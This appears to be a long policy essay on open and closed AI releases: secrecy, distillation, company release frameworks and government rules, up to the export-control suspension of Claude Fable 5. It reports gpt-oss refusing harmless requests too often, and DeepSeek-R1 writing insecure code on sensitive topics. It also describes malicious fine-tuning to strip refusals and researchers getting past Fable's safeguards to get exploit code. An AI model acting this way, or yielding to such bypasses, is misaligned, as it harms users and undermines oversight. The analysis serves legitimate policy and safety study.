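A company can also help rivals by showing that something works. Suppose a rival is considering a $40 million research project that would be worth $200 million if it succeeded. Its managers put the chance of success at 10%, so the expected return is $20 million and they turn the project down. Then Heron's developers launch a product that does what the project was meant to do. The developers don't publish how they did it, but the rival's managers now put the chance of success at 50%. That raises the expected return to $100 million, and the managers approve the project.

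OpenAI's preview of o1 probably had this effect on DeepSeek, but the size of the effect is unclear because DeepSeek may already have been working on long reasoning. Similar results can also appear close together by coincidence. For example, Anthropic says its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis before OpenAI announced its own refutation.

A company cannot sell a model without revealing that what the model does is achievable. It could only delay this by using the model privately for longer. Knowing that a goal is achievable doesn't tell a rival which method works, and the rival may spend $40 million on the wrong one. Failures are easier to hide, and hiding them is valuable too, because a rival that never hears that a method failed may pay to try it again.

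### How long a secret lasts

These paths limit what a company gains by keeping a method out of its papers. Suppose a rival could learn Heron's method in three ways, taking *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ months. Heron's lead time is the shortest of them:

lead time = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃)

Suppose the rival would need 12 months to rediscover the method, 8 months to learn it by hiring someone from Heron's team, and 4 months to get it through distillation. Compared with publishing a paper on the first day, secrecy delays the rival by 4 months. If Heron's developers also block distillation, the delay grows to 8 months. If they instead stop staff from leaving but don't block distillation, the delay is still only 4 months, so they gain nothing for the added expense and resentment.

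A company should therefore find its fastest leak before it spends money on closing the others. Restricting who can use the model is one way to stop distillation. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

The formula assumes that each route takes a known time, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that each route is equally likely to succeed in any month, with averages of 12, 8 and 4 months, and that the routes are independent. The average lead is then

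1 / (1/12 + 1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 2.2 months,

because any of the three might come early. Blocking distillation raises it to 4.8 months. Stopping staff moves raises it to 3.0, so closing a slower route is worth something after all.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats the method as either fully secret or fully known. Distillation gives a rival some of the skill the method produces but little knowledge of the method itself. Suppose distillation gives the rival 60% of the method's benefit after 4 months, a new employee raises this to 90% after 8, and rediscovery supplies the rest after 12.

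| Months | Heron's remaining advantage | If Heron blocks distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 40% | 100% |
| 8 to 12 | 10% | 10% |
| Total, in months of full advantage | 6.0 | 8.4 |

On these figures, secrecy is worth 6 months instead of the 4 given by the simple formula, and blocking distillation adds 2.4 months instead of 4. A rival can also combine pieces of knowledge. A former employee's remark about which approach worked might mean little to most people but a great deal to a team that has already studied 100,000 of Heron's answers. That team might then have the whole method well before it could have got it by any single route.

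Rivals also switch to other models when one is blocked. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If the rival could learn the same skill from another company's model in 5 months, blocking distillation from Heron would delay it by one month instead of four. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model from resellers, which Martindale considers much harder to stop than direct copying. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations this way.

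The formula also leaves out the time a rival needs to apply a published method. If that takes 2 months, and the 4 months for distillation include all the work, keeping the paper secret delays the rival by only 2 months.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now release it in early 2027 or later. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and The Business Times' source expects this to cause part of the delay, so the delay is not a reliable measure of lead time. Moonshot's forecast that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year is about the loss of that computing power, not distillation.

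### Components that need each other

Outsiders can find a fault in an open-weight model without being able to explain it. Nobel and colleagues cite research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. The bias appeared to be in the weights. DeepSeek might have trained the model to do this, or the behaviour might be a side effect of training it to avoid those subjects. The training data would help to distinguish these explanations, but DeepSeek has not published it. A company deciding whether to use the model can act on the finding without knowing the cause, but a regulator considering a penalty would want to know it.

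Anyone who wants to run published weights needs computing power. Suppose Z.ai published the weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters, the planned size of GLM-5.5. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour, running the model around the clock would cost about $41,000 a month. A bank could easily afford that, but most schools could not. Those schools would use the model through a hosting company, which could log their requests just as the original developer could. They could still choose among hosts because the weights would be public.

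A developer has little control over this, because the cost depends on chip prices and export controls, as Paris and Rismani point out.

Researchers need access to a model to check findings about it. After Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw they had found to the companies, the researchers could no longer carry out the attack, so another group cannot repeat the experiment on the current systems. This is good for customers' security but bad for science. With an open-weight model, anyone, including an attacker, could repeat the experiment on the same file years later.

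Nobel and colleagues use the terms "cascading openness" and "cascading closedness" for the way that opening or closing one component affects the others. For example, publishing how a model was trained makes its weights more useful because people can see what they are changing. Conversely, an app with open code gives its users little independence if it relies on a model behind a closed API with secret logging rules.

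The examples of missing data and missing chips are good evidence that opening one component makes it more useful to open others. There is much weaker evidence that it makes developers more likely to do so, and most developers that publish weights still keep their training code private. Nobel and colleagues also describe how openness helped a closed business. Apple adapted its devices to run the open image model Stable Diffusion, but people had to buy an Apple device to benefit.

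There is better evidence that secrecy about one component leads to secrecy about others. Anthropic first kept its weights private to protect its training methods. As rivals learned from the outputs, it began to summarise Claude's reasoning, limit how new API customers could edit earlier parts of a conversation, and require proof of identity from some suspicious accounts. Each step protected something the previous one had left exposed, but also reduced what honest customers and researchers could see or do.

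Since the United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022, Chinese companies have become the leading publishers of open weights. One possible reason is that a company short of chips cannot serve many customers itself, so it gains more users by letting other people run its model. This trend is contrary to Nobel and colleagues' prediction that export controls on chips will probably push developers towards closed models, which are easier to supervise.

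## The release rules developers have set themselves

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it said it would release the model in steps. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed, more fluently than earlier models, and came in four sizes. OpenAI immediately published a research paper, the code for running the model and the weights of the smallest size. It withheld the weights of the three larger sizes, the training code and the training data, which came from about eight million web pages. Its reasons included fears of spam and of racist or otherwise offensive output, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software analyst firm RedMonk.

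| Month in 2019 | Weights released | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper and code for running the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's text, for research on detecting it |
| August | 774 million | A progress report and a template contract for sharing weights with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

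Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. A group at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the largest seemed to add little risk. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

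That outcome doesn't show whether the delay worked. The nine months may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also learned that it could not control the timetable alone. It released only the weights in stages and published the method on the first day, so other groups could replicate GPT-2. By August, more than five had told the company that they had done so. OpenAI never released the full training data.

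### The Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to turn such experiments into general advice. Its 2021 white paper on publishing research has six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should disclose more about their work, including the computing power it used, and discuss how it could cause harm.
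- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project and praise staff who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should consider possible harms during peer review, and set up a separate process for the riskiest papers.

Partnership on AI also describes several ways to time a release. Researchers can delay publication until safeguards exist, release the work in stages, or announce a date in advance so that others can prepare. They can wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result, or set a date for reconsidering what they have withheld. Each component of the work can have its own timetable, so a researcher might publish an insight but hold back the trained model.

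The organisation acknowledged that this could go wrong and described some hypothetical cases. In one, a laboratory publishes the parts of a project that it thinks are safe, and a student uses them to reconstruct the rest. In another, a company delays a release to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without any. In a third, a company claims to be withholding research responsibly when it wants to protect its intellectual property.

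In 2023 Partnership on AI published guidance on releasing models. A developer selects its model's level of capability and planned type of release, from closed development to open weights, and gets a matching list of suggested precautions. For the most capable models, the guidance favours restricted access and gradual release until the developer has more confidence in its safeguards.

Companies now use many of these techniques without following the whole procedure. Moonshot announced a date for Kimi K3's weights, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers, as the 2023 guidance suggests. Chinese developers mostly do not. RedMonk finds that they typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. RedMonk thinks safety reviews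 caused most of the early delays, but that commercial reasons are now a much more likely cause.

The advice on research papers has had less visible effect inside companies. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, began asking authors to discuss the social effects of their work. But a conference has no influence over methods that companies keep to themselves.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI next published a language model's weights in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. It had postponed the release to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained that the weights could not be pulled back once they were out.

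OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. For a hosted model, these can include filters and account bans. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so OpenAI had to ask how dangerous gpt-oss would be without them.

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI answered this by making the larger model as dangerous as they could, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. First, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused. Then they trained it to be better at two dangerous subjects, biology and hacking. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model could search the web. The hacking training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player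 breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers found that the altered model did worse in both subjects than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". It might have let people do slightly more in biology than open-weight models from Chinese developers did, but it was not substantially more capable than the best open models. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

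The comparison with o3 is the more useful of the two, because it does not become more permissive each time another company publishes a stronger model. OpenAI applied its threshold fairly consistently that summer. In July it had started treating ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology, and it kept that model on its own servers.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to criticise the method before release. The reviewers read a draft and non-public details of the training, and had an hour to question the researchers, but they did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test and added a test of correcting laboratory procedures, with questions the model could not have seen in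 training.

The test measured only what capabilities OpenAI's staff could add with the tools of mid-2025, and anyone who kept the weights could try better training methods later. OpenAI also set the threshold itself and judged its own model against it. Many early users complained instead that gpt-oss refused harmless requests too often.

OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights and a detailed account of the test, but withheld the altered model, the base model and most of the training recipe. Within about a week, Jack Morris, then a doctoral student at Cornell, had used low-rank adaptation to make the smaller gpt-oss model continue text much as a base model would. This gave people part of what OpenAI had withheld, though it did not recover the original base model.

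### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to let the public use its model Claude Mythos Preview, even through a server. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain or protect important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

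By early June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to about 200, according to Insurance Journal. Anthropic chose the members, who could use the model to search their own software but did not receive the weights.

Anthropic kept the training method secret too, but published a good deal about what the model could do. It released a long system card, a report on the model's tests and behaviour, and a technical account of some of the flaws the model had found. Most of the flaws had no fix yet, so for some of them Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the company had written the document by April. This lets a developer prove when it made a discovery without telling attackers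 about it.

Anthropic said in the system card that its main safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to restrict the model. The most prominent decision to withhold a model in 2026 was therefore at the discretion of the company's management.

Anthropic released a version of the technology to the public on 9 June. It split one model into two products, according to Insurance Journal. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked requests on subjects such as hacking and biology and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without some of the safeguards, and only Project Glasswing's members could use it. Dianne Penn, who led project management for Anthropic's research, said the company had wanted to release the model for other uses as soon as it safely could while it continued working on hacking.

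This arrangement limits access by subject as well as by person. An accountant could use nearly everything the new model offered, while a security researcher outside the programme got answers from an older model. It works only because Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers.

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards. They spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that works on almost any forbidden request. That is useful evidence, but it cannot rule one out. If testers of this skill found a universal jailbreak every 333 hours on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours:

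e^(−1,000/333) ≈ 0.05

Attackers can spend far more than 1,000 hours once millions of people have access, and they might need only a trick that works for one kind of attack. Anthropic can fix the filters after launch, so it could reasonably accept weaker evidence than OpenAI needed before publishing gpt-oss.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023 and became the best-known American defender of the practice. RedMonk calculates that Meta released some Llama weights on the day it announced the models and others 96 days later. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 family.

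By early 2025, Meta had a written safety framework, which it described as fulfilling the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that it and other companies had signed in May 2024. But when Meta released its first Llama 4 models for download in April 2025, it published no assessment against the framework, and the framework did not promise one, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Meta had followed its own rule.

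#### From Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights. According to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, it also published no paper on the architecture and no account of the training. *Life After Llama* describes the launch as a pivot away from open weights. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that Meta planned to offer open versions eventually, but first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure the release would not add new levels of risk.

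Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) dates the release to 10 August and gives the licence as Apache 2.0. RedMonk, by contrast, describes a period when Meta had announced Glimmer but said its weights were "coming soon".

Meta made Glimmer by distillation. According to a description from Meta that IT-Online reproduces, the company first trained the small model to match the probabilities that Muse Spark gave to possible next words, then used longer documents and examples of agents at work, and finally combined several kinds of post-training. Meta thus released a model with a reduced version of Spark's abilities and outlined how it had made it, but kept Spark's weights secret. Meta said it had assessed Glimmer for open-weight release under its framework.

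#### The promised Spark weights

In the same month, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented open models as a way to compete with Chinese developers and argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects the view that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. That is a reason to give many people access, but a cheap service on Meta's servers might do so without releasing the weights.

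Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after promising them. It called the release Muse Spark Open, and the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised version. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

Meta had opened a strong model, but by then it had newer ones and had not promised to open the strongest. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights. Meta also did not say whether it would open Muse Wonder, which it launched three days before Muse Spark Open, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

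The licence also changed, from Glimmer's Apache licence, which allows nearly any use, to Meta's own licence for Muse Spark Open, which has limited commercial terms. RedMonk reports that Alibaba put the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but placed commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Moonshot also tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. These companies seem willing to give almost unlimited rights to a small model but want a share of the income from a large one.

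#### Meta's written test for open weights

Meta had rewritten its rules by the time it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It has three levels of risk:

| Level before safeguards | Main test | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Release it |
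| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute | Release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute, or releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards cannot control the risk | Continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk |

The rules are stricter for releasing weights than for offering a chatbot. When Meta tests a model's safeguards, it considers attackers who send clever requests and, if the model is open-weight, also those who can train it further. Meta promises to train open-weight models in dangerous subjects itself, to estimate the most that others could get out of them. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss used much the same idea.

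For hacking, Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. A model can reach 75% without being reliable. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the threshold is where

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75, so *p* ≈ 0.13.

A model that solves each challenge about one time in eight goes on to harder tests. Meta rates it as high risk if, for example, it completes an attack on a realistic company network within ten attempts without setting off an alarm.

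The rule is much less clear about what counts as a good safeguard. In an example for biology, Meta suggests that a model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when people use typical tricks to get around its training. An attacker with the weights could get past such a model by asking again, or could remove the refusals altogether. If Meta applies its own requirement to consider further training, no high-risk model could pass with present safeguards, and only models in the lowest category could be released openly. The 40% example suggests a more lenient reading, although Meta does not say it would accept that figure for open weights.

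Meta said in October that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and had met the thresholds for release under its rules, which it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It released the weights before publishing the full evaluation report. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers readers to a model card for detailed results and says the full report will be "available soon".

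This may have complied with the April framework, in which Meta promises a report "in a timely manner" and a prompt update when it moves a model from closed to open release. A missing report is more serious for weights than for a chatbot, because Meta could still restrict a chatbot if critics found a mistake.

### How the companies' rules compare

Each company's document uses its own names for risk levels. The table lists each company's main rules, and its practices where it has no clear rule.

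| Developer | Weights | Methods | Findings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tested gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning and required it to stay below "High" | No release test in its safety framework | Publishes safety tests with major models | Management, on the advice of a safety group |
| Anthropic | Keeps Claude's secret, with rules to prevent theft | No release test in its safety policy | Publishes regular risk reports, with redactions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
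| Google | Keeps Gemini's secret, publishes Gemma's | Reportedly delays strategic papers for six months | Publishes safety tests, and aims to tell governments about some serious risks | Internal review bodies |
| Meta | Allows for attackers who train the model further | No release test in its safety framework | Promises preparedness reports, without trade secrets | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
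| Z.ai | Publishes them, after a safety delay for GLM-5.3 | Describes some of them in technical reports | Publishes test settings and a list of software flaws | The company itself |

All five leave the final decision to people inside the company. At Meta, it rests with the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who also led the development of the models that need approval. Meta provides for review by other teams and oversight by its board, and was developing a procedure for staff to report breaches anonymously. Even so, he has reasons to want both an early launch and a careful assessment. Anthropic's outside reviewers can criticise its reports but cannot stop a release.

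The companies also require different evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe tests for specific dangerous abilities and try to match safeguards to the results. Google's framework focuses on how well the company should protect weights from theft as a model becomes more dangerous. Its researchers acknowledge that this protects the public only if other developers take similar care. Z.ai, a Chinese company, signed the 2024 safety commitments, promising to publish a framework with risk thresholds, but none of the twelve companies whose published policies METR compared in 2025 was Chinese.

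Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had no common standard for releasing weights, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The GLM-5.3 case shows this was still true a year later. The researchers propose that how openly a model may be released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. That would require agreement on the tests and on who may overrule a developer whose model fails them.

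Most of the rules bind a company only as long as it wants them to. OpenAI added a clause in 2025 that lets it relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise to pause development, whatever its competitors did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. Both companies announced the changes, and rules do need revision to stay current. But a company is most likely to revise a rule when following it would be against its interests. Companies are less free to ignore their published rules now that California requires large developers to have a safety framework and comply with it.

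### What the rules leave out

A company's safety framework usually takes effect when the company trains or releases a model, not when it publishes a method. Suppose Heron's developers discover an inexpensive way to make any open-weight model much better at finding software flaws, and describe it in a paper. Rules like Meta's would require them to test a new version of Heron that used the technique, but not to test what other people could do by applying it to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Yet the paper might increase the danger more than releasing Heron would.

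Meta comes closest to addressing this when it lists research papers and weights among the things it shares for transparency. It says that sharing weights should be consistent with the framework's procedures, but sets no similar test for papers. Its description of how it trained Glimmer was too general to help an attacker much. The framework doesn't say who at Meta should decide whether to publish a more specific one.

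The rules on findings are more developed, but they have large exceptions. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promises that its safety reports will explain the results, the reasons for each release and where the tests fell short. The framework lets the company remove trade secrets if it explains the removals as far as it safely can. It also leaves out the detailed steps of the disasters it tests for, because publishing them might help someone cause one. Anthropic lets METR compare its public report with the full one, but Meta does not promise to let an outsider do the same.

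Companies also have rules about releasing methods and findings, but mostly keep them internal. The public learned about Google DeepMind's six-month embargo from the *Financial Times*, and about OpenAI's policies on sensitive information when the company dismissed three researchers for allegedly breaking them. Nobody outside Google can check whether a delayed paper met the conditions for delay, whereas outsiders can check Muse Spark Open against Meta's published thresholds, at least once the full report is out.

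## What governments require, encourage and restrict

Some of what companies once promised voluntarily is now required by law. The European Union and California require certain developers to publish information about their training data and safety tests, and New York will soon require safety disclosures too. None of them requires a developer to publish its weights or its full training method.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

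The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. It binds any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Each developer has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to regulators on request
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need
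- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A developer that releases its model as open source is exempt from the first two duties, but not the others. To qualify, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The developer can keep its training code secret, although the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires releasing it.

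The exemption is generous, because a regulator can't learn much from published weights about how the developer trained the model. The EU kept the other two duties because an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright. Under the official template for the training-data summary, large developers should list the top 10% of internet domains from which they collected text, ranked by how much content they took from each.

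Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, exclude licences that limit a model to research or require very large users to get separate permission. The licences for Llama 4 and Kimi K3 would probably be excluded for the second reason. A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model.

Models with "systemic risk" cannot use the exemption at all. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, so a model like it would reach the threshold after

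10²⁵ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 42 trillion tokens.

This is a crude measure of danger. GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from further training of a base model, which may add a lot of ability with relatively little computing power. The Commission can also designate a model based on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the Act's preamble, an open licence does not by itself excuse a developer from these duties, which may be harder to carry out after an open release. The EU therefore allows a company to publish the weights of a very capable model, but expects it to deal with the risks first. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

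### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased weights.

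When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The same duties apply whether customers download the weights or use the model through a server.

California receives some findings that the public does not. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also regularly give the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

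A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The permitted grounds would probably cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. Unlike Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the law doesn't give an independent reviewer the full version to compare with the public one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was improper.

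New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for publication and redaction closely follow California's, but companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so the law now mainly regulates what companies disclose about dangerous models.

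California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which covers many more developers than SB 53. Since January 2026, companies that offer generative AI to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

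### Federal policy in the United States

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published a report on open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the marginal risk of these models and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

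In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, so a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre, but not to post them online for everyone. The rule would have protected secret weights from foreign governments, but it did not address the danger of publication. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

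Trump's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, encourages open-source and open-weight models, partly because American officials want people around the world to build on American models instead of Chinese ones. It lets developers decide whether to release a model, and proposes to help universities and start-ups get computing power. It also calls for federally funded researchers to disclose non-sensitive datasets that they use with AI models.

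#### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump later issued an executive order on models with advanced hacking capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days.

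The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are covered. Developers receive the results only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order thus gives the government more evidence about dangerous models without making that evidence public.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that Trump's order does not authorise a compulsory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. A company could still publish a covered model's weights. However, Wilson Sonsini noted that the order's assurance about licensing does not mention export controls.

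#### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their foreword, the chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace than the equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

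The report makes 12 recommendations, including developing American open-weight models, listing the AI components in software, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Some would require Congress to pass legislation. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was already advancing in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

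The committees' proposed ban would restrict who may use weights, since Congress cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing them. The ban might keep a Chinese model out of a power station, but it would not stop criminals from running the same model. The report has a classified annex, so the public cannot check all of its evidence.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and on the company's own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular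 frontier model.

The technology website Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software lost access to it without warning, even if all their staff were American.

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was:

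- David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the trick made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An unnamed official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described a narrow trick that had revealed a few minor flaws, all of them already known. It said the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

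Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting this result, but other people with the Amazon report could check it.

#### Whether using a model is an export

The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has regularly used such letters for chip sales to China.

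*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains why the restriction's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the restriction applied to nearly all foreigners. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the statute clearly makes using a model an export.

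American law can treat releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department previously held that a cloud company is not the exporter of technology its customers create on its computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

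Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's skills through distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay suggests that this possibility may not be enough to count as this kind of export, by comparison with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs does not count, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been trying to control:

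| Target | Legal argument | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Strongest, because they are the technology itself | Customers never receive them, so the order would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff |
| Dangerous answers | Plausible if an answer contains information needed to build controlled hacking tools | Justifies blocking those answers, but a ban on all use only if filters don't work |
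| All use of the model | Weakest | Reaches every foreign customer, including those with harmless requests |

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

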